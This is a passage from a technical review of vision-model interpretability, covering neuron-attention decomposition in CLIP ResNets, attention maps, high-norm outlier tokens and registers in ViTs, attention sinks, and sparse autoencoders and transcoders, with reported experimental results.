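The ViT decomposition doesn't work on a whole CLIP ResNet, because the ReLU after each addition keeps the final state from being a simple sum of the blocks' outputs. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, avoided the problem by starting after the last ReLU. Only attention pooling remains between that point and the output, and once its attention weights are known it is a linear operation. The embedding is then a sum over neurons n, pooling heads h and positions i:

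M(I) = Σ_n Σ_h Σ_i α_i^h · z_i^n · W^{n,h}

where z_i^n is the activation of neuron n at position i, and W^{n,h} is the fixed vector that head h writes for that neuron. These are the same kind of neurons that Goh and colleagues had studied.

With ordinary average pooling and a linear map, the output would also be a sum over neurons, each with a single output vector. Attention pooling gives each neuron a separate vector for every head. Bu and Gandelsman mainly used OpenAI's RN50x16, which has 48 pooling heads, so a neuron's influence on the output can point in different directions depending on which heads attend to the places where the neuron is active.

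They report that one direction is enough to describe each neuron-head pair, with zero-shot accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. This is almost inevitable given the formula, since a pair's contribution is always the same vector multiplied by a number. It is more informative that a whole neuron needs more than one direction. Accuracy fell to 66.9% with one direction per neuron and was only 70.0% with four. In the ViT, by contrast, a neuron's combined effect through all later heads was close to one-dimensional. It is not known why the two encoders differ, and the comparison isn't exact because the ViT neurons lie several layers before the output.

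Only some of the pairs matter, since accuracy fell by about five points when the researchers kept the top 20% and averaged out the rest. Some pairs are also more specific than the neurons they belong to, though others remain polysemantic. Neuron 624 responds most to butterflies in general, but paired with head 21 it responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. However, the algorithm that describes pairs in words labeled this one just "butterfly". The researchers found such sub-concepts by having ChatGPT compare top images and then checking some of them by eye.

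Bu and Gandelsman also used the pairs to label regions of images in PASCAL Context, a dataset with labels for many objects and surfaces in each scene. The overlap between predicted and true regions, as a share of their combined area, averaged 26.2%. MaskCLIP, an earlier method, reached 22.8% on the same encoder, while the best method for a CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 40.1%. The ResNet has a coarser final grid, with one position for every 32 pixels in each direction instead of the ViT's 16. Methods for ViTs can also use intermediate layers, whereas this decomposition covers only the ResNet's last layer.

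## Attention maps and the high-norm tokens that distort them

The patch contributions that Gandelsman and colleagues computed for CLIP combine how much attention a patch receives with what a head copies from it, whereas an attention map plots only the attention. The map shows the image as a grid that is brighter where the model attends more strongly, and many people have read it as a picture of where the model looks. An analyst has to compute a similar heatmap for a convnet afterwards, usually from gradients, but a ViT computes attention weights every time it runs, so its maps seemed to offer an explanation without extra computation.

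### Making and testing an attention map

The simplest map averages the class token's last-layer attention weights over heads. In ViT-B/16, the 196 weights on patches form a 14×14 grid. As in the CLIP maps, earlier layers have already mixed information across patches, so the information at a bright spot may not come from the pixels beneath it.

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed for language models in 2020, follows attention back through all the layers. If A_l is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, rollout computes

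Ã_l = ½ (A_l + I), M = Ã_L · … · Ã_2 · Ã_1

Adding the identity matrix I accounts for the skip connection. The class token's row of M is the map. Suppose the class token gives patch A a weight of 0.8 in one layer, and patch A gives patch B a weight of 0.6 in the layer before. After halving, this route adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to B's score, and rollout sums over all such routes. Rollout ignores what the heads copy and what the MLP blocks do. It also produces the same map for every class, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog it can't separate the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog".

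Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf dealt with the last problem in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021). They start from the score for one class and pass it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. This gives each attention weight a relevance, collected in a matrix R_l for each head. They multiply each relevance by the gradient of the class score with respect to the same attention weight, set negative products to zero and average over heads:

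Ā_l = I + mean over heads of ( ∇A_l ⊙ R_l )⁺

Multiplying these matrices across layers, as in rollout, gives a separate map for each class. If a head attends strongly to a patch but the class score doesn't depend on that attention, the patch gets almost no credit. A later, simpler version uses the attention weights in place of R_l.

Insertion and deletion tests measure how much the regions highlighted by such a map affect the model's output. In a deletion test, the researcher blanks out parts of the image, starting with the brightest on the map, and reruns the model after each step. With a good map, the probability of the class falls quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order, so a larger area is better. In both tests, the partly erased images are unlike the training images,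 and the model may be reacting to the blanks. Researchers also compare maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects. This tests whether a map highlights the object, but Ghiasi and colleagues found that ViTs also use the background.

### DINO's attention maps

In 2021 Mathilde Caron and colleagues at Facebook AI published DINO, a method for training a ViT without labels. A student network learns to match a teacher network's output for a different crop of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The class token's attention in the trained model's last layer closely followed the outlines of objects, although the training data did not mark objects or their boundaries.

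Other researchers soon used DINO's last attention layer in LOST, a method for finding objects without labels. LOST compares the vectors of all patches and starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, because background patches tend to resemble one another. It then adds related patches until it can draw a box. On the VOC 2007 photographs, its box matched an object in 61.9% of images.

### Outlier tokens in larger models

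DINOv2, the successor to DINO, does better on most tasks, but LOST scored only 35.3% on the same photographs when it used one of the DINOv2 models. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) looked for the cause. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the image, and the patch tokens there had an unusually large norm, which is the length of a token's vector. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had an output norm below 100, while 2.37% had one above 150. Typical outliers were about ten times as long as other tokens.

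In that 40-layer model, the outliers separated from the other tokens around layer 15, and they appeared only after a third of training was complete. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. Size alone doesn't explain the outliers, because OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a later, label-trained version of DeiT) had them even in the Base size. The original DINO had none. Darcet and colleagues could not determine which aspects of training were responsible.

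The researchers found that the outliers occur in patches that are very similar to their four neighbours, as patches of sky or plain wall would be. They measured this similarity right after the patch embedding, before any attention. To see what the tokens contained at the output, they trained linear models to predict various things from a single token.

| Predicted from one token | Ordinary patch token | Outlier token | Class token |
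|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | not reported |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | not reported |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

An outlier token on a patch of sky therefore contains little information about the sky and a lot about the aircraft elsewhere in the picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model learns to recognise redundant patches, discards their content and uses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

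If that is right, giving the model spare tokens should stop it from using patches this way. Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input. Like the class token, a register doesn't correspond to any patch, but the model discards its output. When they trained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches in all three, and in DINOv2 the high norms moved to the registers. One register was enough to remove the artifacts from the attention maps, and four add less than 2% to the computation.

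Adding registers left accuracy about the same or slightly higher. With DINOv2, LOST's score on VOC 2007 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, still short of the original DINO, and with DeiT-III it rose from 11.7% to 27.1%. With OpenCLIP it fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, where the outliers hardly showed even without registers. The heads' value matrices seem to filter out the outliers, so little of their content gets through even though they appear as spots in the attention weights.

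### Tracing the outliers to a few neurons

Registers require training a model from scratch. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found what creates the outliers and moved them in already trained models, mainly an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

In measurements taken after every attention block and MLP block for 1,000 ImageNet images, the largest patch norm jumped at the MLP block of layer 6. The class token began attending strongly to single patches only after that jump. Fewer than ten neurons in that block were consistently very active at the patch with the largest norm, and maps of their activity matched the positions of all the high-norm outliers in an image.

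Neurons in earlier layers showed the same pattern, so the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over outlier positions and kept the ten neurons with the highest averages up to layer 5, which they call register neurons. To test them, they chose a patch at random, copied each register neuron's highest activation to that patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier then appeared at the chosen patch, and the class token's attention shifted there too. By choosing several patches, they could arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart.

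Two controls make the causal claim convincing. Applying the same edit to random neurons from the same layers did not move the outliers, and neither did giving those neurons the register neurons' high activations. High activation alone is therefore not enough, and the direction in which a neuron writes to the residual stream matters. In DINOv2 ViT-L/14, the outliers arose at the MLP block of layer 17, and editing 45 neurons moved them.

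Jiang and colleagues then added an empty token to the input and moved the outliers there. This test-time register raised LOST's score with DINOv2 on VOC 2007 from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with registers. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. They also moved outliers onto misleading words in photographs, which cut the success rate of typographic attacks on CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the words instead cut it to 7.6%, which supports the finding that an outlier loses the content of its own patch.

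Removing the outliers by setting the register neurons to zero lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Jiang and colleagues recovered all the lost accuracy by adding a fixed key and value to each attention head, averaged from a test-time register's keys and values over 1,000 images. These vectors are the same for every image, so they can't carry information about a particular one. Although the linear models of Darcet and colleagues showed that outlier tokens contain information about the image, this CLIP model seems to need them mainly as somewhere to direct attention, at least for zero-shot classification.

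### Attention sinks and massive activations

Language models have similar tokens, called attention sinks, which draw a large share of attention whatever they contain. A few entries in these tokens' vectors have extremely large values, called massive activations. A common explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. If one token's value vector is close to zero, the head can put its weight there and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

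*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that sinks usually sit on the first token in language models and on redundant patches, such as plain background, in ViTs. They seem to form in similar ways in both. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations in language models emerge abruptly within one layer, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them as occupying fixed entries that hardly depend on the input. Register neurons in OpenCLIP also write strongly to the same few entries of the residual stream, including 408 and 579, although single entries normally have no special role. Massive activations stay below about 500 in ViTs, however, while in language models they can reach 10,000 times the average activation.

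A large norm and strong attention don't always go together. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) suppressed massive activations in language models, but the attention sinks remained. In ViTs, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found bright spots in DINOv2-L's attention maps without matching high norms at the output. This mismatch may come from measuring norms at the output. Jiang and colleagues saw the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in the final layer, so the tokens could still have had high norms when that layer computed its attention.

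### Whether registers solve the problem

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the original experiments and confirmed most of them for DINOv2. They also found that outliers in two smaller models, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, predicted an image's class about ten points better than ordinary patch tokens did. In models that shrink the grid from layer to layer, outliers were only two points better in Swin-S and almost six points worse in PVT-b2. High-norm tokens therefore do not store global information in every attention-based model.

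Sinks that look the same in an attention map can do different things, even within one ViT. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) separates them by the length of their value vectors. In the early and middle layers of the largest DINOv2 model, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal, so heads that attended to them added almost nothing. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and heads used them to add nearly the same vector to every token, which the paper calls broadcasting.

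They tested the distinction by changing the sinks' value vectors. Setting the vector to zero hardly changed the model's final patch tokens for the near-empty sinks but changed them a lot for the broadcasting ones. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value with the sink value from another image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. These heads therefore broadcast largely the same content for every image, which fits the success of the fixed keys and values in OpenCLIP.

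In DINOv2 with registers, most sinks of each kind had moved to the registers. Preventing one kind can encourage the other. Fesser and colleagues trained a ViT-L with gates that let heads suppress their own output. Near-empty sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that high norms are a late symptom of something else. They measured how similar each patch token is to the class token at the output, and counted how often the most similar patch lay inside the box around the object. For ResNets, they used the average over all positions instead of the class token.

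| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| DINO | 71.1% | 45.3% | not reported |

Registers removed the high norms but not the bias toward background, which DINO also shows without any high-norm tokens. In a label-trained ViT, the score was low from the start of training. Shi and colleagues call the cause lazy aggregation. The label applies to the whole image, most patches are background, and attention lets information about the object spread into the background patches. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-S, the score rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

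In a kind of deletion test, they also blanked out more than half of the image, starting with the patches most similar to the class token. This did not reduce accuracy, while blanking out the least similar patches reduced it sharply, so the pixels beneath the most similar tokens evidently matter little. The test doesn't prove that the class token got its information from those tokens, because two tokens can be similar without either reading from the other. The rival accounts may also describe different things, since lazy aggregation concerns what patch tokens contain and sinks concern where heads attend.

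It is less clear what the registers themselves contain. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on both types of token and associated registers with objects and outliers with texture. But they used DINOv2-small, a size in which Darcet and colleagues had found no outliers, and counted the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers. Removing a register's five most active features changed the model's representation by 48%, and removing the five least active changed it by 47%, so the effect has little to do with what the features mean.

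Developers have adopted registers anyway. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated ViT design, includes four by default and attributes its cleaner maps to registers together with relative position embeddings.

### What an attention map can show

A raw attention map shows which tokens a set of heads took information from, and in what proportions. Elhage and colleagues split attention heads into a query-key part and an output-value part, and the map shows only the result of the query-key part. A bright patch may therefore contribute nothing, or the same vector as in every other image. The map also doesn't show how the information reached the token in earlier layers or whether the answer depended on it.

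Removing the spots doesn't fix these omissions, and it doesn't always make a map more useful for locating objects. Jiang and colleagues turned last-layer maps into outlines and compared them with hand-drawn ones. For DINOv2, trained registers raised the share of correctly classified pixels from 87.6% to 91.4% but lowered the average overlap with the hand-drawn outlines from 38.3% to 33.9%. For OpenCLIP, a test-time register raised the average overlap from 34.7% to 40.0% but lowered the share of correctly classified pixels from 76.0% to 74.2%.

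In vision-language models, which feed a ViT's output to a language model, attention maps can also change with little effect on behaviour. *Mind the Spike* (2026) finds that some of these models' attention sinks come from the ViT's high-norm tokens and others arise inside the language model. When Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, spots disappeared from the language model's attention to the image, but the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) similarly reports that in models with full attention, removing a visual sink changes the map but hardly changes the answers.

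Weighting attention by gradients, as Chefer and colleagues did, should filter out many of these spots. *DEX-AR* (2026), a heatmap method for vision-language models, gives examples of background tokens that receive strong attention but have a negligible gradient for the predicted word. But a gradient measures only the effect of a very small change, and the edit that lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 16 points was large. A raw map helps a researcher decide which heads and patches to examine, but the researcher has to change them and check the output to find out whether the model depends on them.

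## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders on vision transformers

Attention maps don't show what the tokens contain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can show this by breaking a token's vector into a few features from a large dictionary. Teams at Anthropic and elsewhere popularized SAEs from 2023 onwards by applying them to language models, where people could name many of the features. Training an SAE requires only a collection of activation vectors, so researchers can use the method on a ViT almost unchanged. They have also trained SAEs on InceptionV1 and image generators.

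### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from z. In the TopK version, which goes back to work on images by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey in 2013, the two are

z = TopK( ReLU( W_enc (x − b) ) ), x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is b plus a sum of at most k of these directions, each multiplied by its activation.

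Suppose activations have only two entries and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0) for fur, (0, 1) for wheels and (0.6, 0.8) for lettering. Let k be 1, leave out b, and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. For x = (1.3, 1.5), the encoder's scores are 1.3 for fur, 1.5 for wheels and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98 for lettering. TopK keeps only the lettering score, so the decoder returns 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.188, 1.584), which misses x by (0.112, −0.084). Someone reading the two entries separately would conclude that the patch contained fur and wheels, and 1.3 times the fur direction plus 1.5 times the wheels direction does rebuild x exactly. The activation alone therefore doesn't determine which features are present. The SAE selects lettering because it can use only one feature and lettering has the highest score.

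In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the patch tokens of CLIP's ViT-L/14, which have 1,024 entries each. They used BatchTopK with k = 30. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations in a batch of n tokens, so a complicated patch can use more than k features. Instead of TopK, other SAEs penalize the sum of the activations or learn a separate threshold for each feature (JumpReLU).

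Some features stop activating early in training and never recover, because a feature that is always zero gets no training signal. Ro and colleagues dealt with these dead features by adding a second task. They temporarily switched on the most promising dead features and trained them to predict the error x − x̂ that the live features left.

### Testing a feature by changing it

As with neurons, an analyst usually guesses what a feature means from the images that activate it most. An SAE makes the guess easy to test, because the decoder converts any change to z back into a change to the ViT's activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) encode an activation, record the error e = x − x̂, change one or more features, decode the result and add e back. They then run the rest of the model and compare its output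 with the original output.

In the toy example, setting the lettering feature to zero leaves only the error, (0.112, −0.084). Without the step that adds the error back, the output could change even if no feature were edited, because x̂ is an imperfect copy of x.

Stevens and colleagues report that changing features for bird markings changed the predicted species in the expected way. In segmentation, they could suppress features for "sand" or "grass" without changing the labels on the rest of the scene. These tests show that the model uses a feature's direction, but they don't prove that the feature's description is complete. If a feature described as "lettering" also responded to white paper, suppressing it would remove both.

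Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features have a specific effect. They set one feature of a CLIP ViT-B/32 to a very high value in every patch and recorded how the model's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. Their steerability score for feature f is

S_f = average over images of Σ_v ( p′_v − p_v )²

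where p_v and p′_v are the probabilities of word v before and after the change. If the feature moves all the probability to one previously unlikely word, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n such words, the score is about 1/n. The researchers called a feature steerable above 0.10, which corresponds to about ten words. In layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 features passed, and about 100 of those sent nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon".

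The proportion was similar for the model's own neurons, but there are more SAE features. In a 25% sample of each, the features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons about 50. The values in this experiment lie far outside the normal range, so the score measures how a feature can affect the output when forced to those values, which may differ from its effect in ordinary photographs.

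Suppressing features is a less artificial test. Joseph and colleagues turned off features for blond hair when classifying gender in portraits, features for land and water in Waterbirds, and features for written words in typographic attacks. This improved performance on all three tasks and defended against typographic attacks better than earlier methods. Suppression worked best in the middle layers, where the head-by-head decomposition of Gandelsman and colleagues is hard to apply.

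### Features in CLIP and DINOv2

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on CLIP and on DINOv2 and looked for the same concepts in both. One CLIP feature responds to the Rio de Janeiro cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to car accidents, plane crashes, cartoon crashes and damaged metal. When they searched the DINOv2 SAE with the same pictures of Brazil, they found a feature that responded to them, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. The DINOv2 feature closest to the crash feature did not respond to some of the crash examples.

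They conclude that captions teach a model cultural and abstract concepts that images alone do not. Ghiasi and colleagues likewise found neurons for abstract themes only in a CLIP-trained ViT. The evidence that DINOv2 lacks these concepts is weaker than the evidence that CLIP has them, because a model can represent a concept that has no feature in the SAE's dictionary. The model may represent it in several pieces, or in a direction that the SAE did not learn. CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images, which could explain some of the difference.

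Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) looked for common features more directly by training universal SAEs jointly on several vision models. This extends the search for neurons that recur in different networks to features that no single neuron represents. Joint training favours common features because a feature that serves several models reduces the total error more than one that serves a single model. The number of shared features in such a dictionary is therefore a biased estimate of how much the models have in common.

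### How many features a patch needs

Image patches seem to need many more features than words do. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs with a sparsity penalty in which a typical patch of CLIP ViT-B/32 activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in the language model GPT-2. Patches in the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put the subject, activated more features than patches at the edge. The class token activated few features in the early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7, when it starts to gather information about the whole image.

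*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit with more than 75 image and video transformers and more than 80 trained SAEs. It also reports that good vision SAEs can be much less sparse than language SAEs. One explanation is that a patch contains colours, textures, edges and parts of objects at once, while a writer has already singled out each word. But the number of active features also depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty and the size of the dictionary, and researchers set it in advance when they train a TopK SAE. Ro and colleagues chose 30 active features per patch for the same family of models. A fair comparison of images with text would hold reconstruction quality constant.

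*Prisma* also reports that replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's imperfect copy sometimes lowered the model's loss, so the model did its task better. The SAE may discard noise that was interfering with the task. The improvement is useful to people using the model, but it is a problem for interpretability because it shows that the copy is not doing exactly what the original activations did.

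### How features develop during training

SAEs can also show when features appear during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a very small ViT on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved copies along the way. They trained SAEs with 960 features on the class token at different layers and epochs. They tracked each feature by comparing the images that activated it at one layer and epoch with those that activated it at another.

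They made this comparison in two ways. They applied the original SAE to the other layer's activations, which fails if the network has kept the feature but rotated its direction. They also looked for the best match in a separate SAE trained on the other layer, which fails if that SAE happened not to learn the feature. They used the higher of the two scores.

Features moved mostly towards earlier layers, especially in the first part of training. In the most affected regions, the average shift was about 2.5 layers, and the share of features that moved deeper never exceeded 4%. Deep layers settled first, and early layers were still less stable at the end of training. Features also became more specific to single ImageNet classes. In the sample the researchers classified, 70 of 825 features were class-specific after the first epoch and 461 of 1,406 after the last.

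One interpretation is that late layers first learn to detect something, and earlier layers then take over detecting it. However, the results come only from the class token of one small model trained with labels. Since the class token changes little in the first half of a ViT, the pattern in early layers may differ for patch tokens.

### Transcoders as replacements for MLP blocks

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder learns to approximate the computation of an MLP block, using a sparse set of features to predict the block's output vector from its input vector. If the prediction is accurate enough, the model can run with the transcoder in place of the block.

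Anthropic researchers extended the idea to language models' layers as a group in 2025, with cross-layer transcoders. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied these to CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. For each token t, the features of layer i and the predicted output of the MLP block in layer j are

z_{i,t} = TopK( ReLU( E_i x_{i,t} ) ), ŷ_{j,t} = Σ_{i ≤ j} D_{i→j} z_{i,t}

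Here x_{i,t} is the input to layer i's MLP block, E_i is that layer's encoder, and D_{i→j} is a decoder that converts features of layer i into output for layer j. A feature found in layer 2 can therefore contribute to the output of layers 2 to 12 without being encoded again in each. The researchers set k to 128 and gave each layer 12,288 features. Twelve layers need 78 decoders. Together, the encoders and decoders have about 850 million weights, compared with about 57 million in the MLP blocks they replace. The replacement is still easier to interpret because few features are active at a time.

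They trained the transcoders on activations from the intact model, then replaced MLP blocks with them and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| MLP blocks replaced | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.42% | 84.34% |
| All 12 layers, class token only | 80.86% | 84.02% |
| Last 5 layers, all tokens | 80.44% | 84.32% |
| Last 9 layers, all tokens | 75.36% | 82.64% |
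| All 12 layers, all tokens | 68.90% | 80.94% |

In ViT-B/32, replacing every block for the class token raised accuracy by 0.44 points, which may be chance. Replacing every block for all tokens lowered it by 11.5 points. Almost all of this loss came from the patches, since replacing the blocks for patches alone left accuracy at 68.74%.

Chatzoudis and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on where each output comes from. They measure the share of an output that source layer i accounts for by projecting its contribution onto the total:

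C_{i→j} = ⟨ D_{i→j} z_i , ŷ_j ⟩ / ‖ŷ_j‖²

The shares add up to one. For patches, most of each output came from features of the same layer, while the class token's output came from features spread over many layers, so an error in any one layer may affect it less.

The class token is also an easier case because transcoders replace the MLP blocks for only one token in 50. The original blocks still process ViT-B/32's 49 image patches, and attention still passes the results to the class token. The MLP blocks may add little to the class token itself, which would fit the small loss that Gandelsman and colleagues saw when they replaced the blocks' direct contributions with their averages. Replacing each MLP output on the class token with a constant average would show how much the transcoders contribute to the 80.86%.

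Errors in the patches build up because attention passes a slightly wrong patch vector on to all the other tokens, and the next transcoder then receives inputs unlike any in its training data. The accuracy loss varies with the setup. It was only 3.4 points in ViT-B/16, perhaps because each of its smaller patches contains less of the image. In ViT-B/32, accuracy was 71.60% with JumpReLU and 60.26% with a version of TopK that also allows negative features.

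The cross-layer design did not make the replacement more accurate. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 80.46% for the class token and 70.10% for all tokens. The case for the cross-layer version depends on the shares of credit it assigns to source layers, which Chatzoudis and colleagues tested in the final MLP block of ViT-B/32. Removing the contribution of the highest-ranked source layer lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four of twelve left it at 80.56%. The ranking was less convincing on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, where keeping the top four layers (59.96%) was hardly better than removing the top one (59.68%). The tests removed a contribution by setting it to zero, which also removes any part that is the same for every image, so some of the lost accuracy may not reflect a loss of information about the particular image.

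The transcoders give readable features on either side of each attention head but don't model the step between them. The heads keep their original weights, and the sum for ŷ_{j,t} includes only features of the same token t. Chatzoudis and colleagues leave attention to future work, so the method can't yet trace a complete circuit from patches to answer.

### Whether the features mean anything to people

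Most of the evidence that SAE features are interpretable is selected examples, so several groups have tried to score whole dictionaries. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a monosemanticity score that doesn't need labels. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on images that activate the feature strongly. A feature that responds only to parrots should score high, because pictures of parrots resemble one another, and a feature that responds to both parrots and staplers should score lower.

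Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared this score with other measures in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a network represents concepts as nearly perpendicular directions, and each activation is a sum of a few of them. They trained three types of SAE on patch tokens from three ViTs (DINOv2, a standard ViT and SigLIP), using three sets of photographs, for 27 combinations in all.

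They also adapted a test from language-model research. A program splits images into a 4×4 grid and describes each square in words. A language model receives the descriptions for five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the activation in each square, and generates an explanation of what the feature represents. It then uses this explanation to predict the activations for ten new images from their descriptions. Five of these images strongly activate the feature and five are random. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions, the score fell from about 0.35 to zero, so the test depends on what the images show.

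All 27 SAEs reconstructed the activations well, explaining at least 89% of the variance. But the average autointerpretability score ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43, and the monosemanticity score never exceeded 0.11. Pach and colleagues got roughly 0.1 to 0.6, but they trained their SAEs on a single vector for the whole image. The autointerpretability and monosemanticity scores are both supposed to measure interpretability, but they were not clearly related to each other or strongly related to any other measure.

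Three pairs of measures correlated, though only one in the expected direction, so the abstract's claim that the measures do not correlate with one another is slightly too strong. For example, SAEs with fewer active features tended to have pairs of almost identical directions, whereas the hypothesis predicts that sparse features and well-separated directions occur together.

The low scores may not hold for vision SAEs in general. By the researchers' measure, about half of all features were active at once in one type of SAE and about a fifth in another, so these were hardly sparse. By comparison, about 1% were active in the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained with 64 times as many features as stream entries. In the third type, matching-pursuit SAEs, under 1% were active, and autointerpretability scores averaged 0.35 over the nine combinations, against 0.26 and 0.08 for the other two types.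 A feature can also score low because its description is poor, for example if it responds to a subtle texture but the captions say only "brown and rough". Human and model scores correlated at 0.62, but this check covered only 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) uses photographs that people had already labelled instead of captions. One dataset labels birds with attributes such as "striped belly", and the other, COCO, lists the objects in everyday scenes. For each attribute, the researchers look for the SAE feature whose on/off pattern best matches the labels. They then set aside the images that this feature accounts for and look for another that fits the rest, up to a total of three features. They allow several features because SAEs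 often split a concept. One feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies, with neither matching "striped belly" alone.

A feature can also match a label by coincidence, for example by responding to the habitat where striped birds live. To rule this out, the researchers had an image generator change one attribute of a bird, or remove one kind of object from a scene, and they checked the results by hand. Their score for the edited pairs is

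TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in whether any feature matched to the new attribute is active, and Δ_rem is the same for the attribute that was taken away. If the "striped" features came on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" features went off in 40%, the score would be 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.

As a basic check, Klotz and colleagues ran each measure on an untrained SAE and on random activations. Their own two scores fell sharply. The monosemanticity score hardly changed, and a third measure, which tests whether similar images stay close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The monosemanticity score probably held steady because similar images have similar embeddings, so even a random direction gives them similar activations. They acknowledge that the score's designers meant it for single features, not for averages over a dictionary.

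On CLIP embeddings of the bird photographs, TopK SAEs matched the labels more closely as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but their response to edited images peaked at a small dictionary size and then dropped steeply. For most types of SAE trained on COCO, the response to edits declined once the dictionary exceeded 512 to 1,024 features. It declined less for JumpReLU SAEs and for Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. Simple classifiers trained directly on the embeddings matched the labels far better than any SAE, so the SAEs had isolated only part of the relevant information in the embeddings.

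These results favour moderately sized dictionaries, at least for labelled concepts. The evaluation doesn't count features for real concepts that nobody labelled, and large dictionaries probably contain more of those. Klotz and colleagues also used whole-image embeddings and at most 4,096 features, a very different setup from the patch-level dictionaries of Stevens and of Ro.

### Local and global features

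A feature can be correctly named "dog" whether it combines evidence from the whole animal or responds to a patch of fur. Ro and colleagues tried to separate these cases by cutting two overlapping crops from an image, shifted by one patch in each direction. The patches in the overlap are identical in both crops, but their positions and some of their surroundings differ. If a feature depends on what is in a patch, its activation should stay on the same content in both crops.

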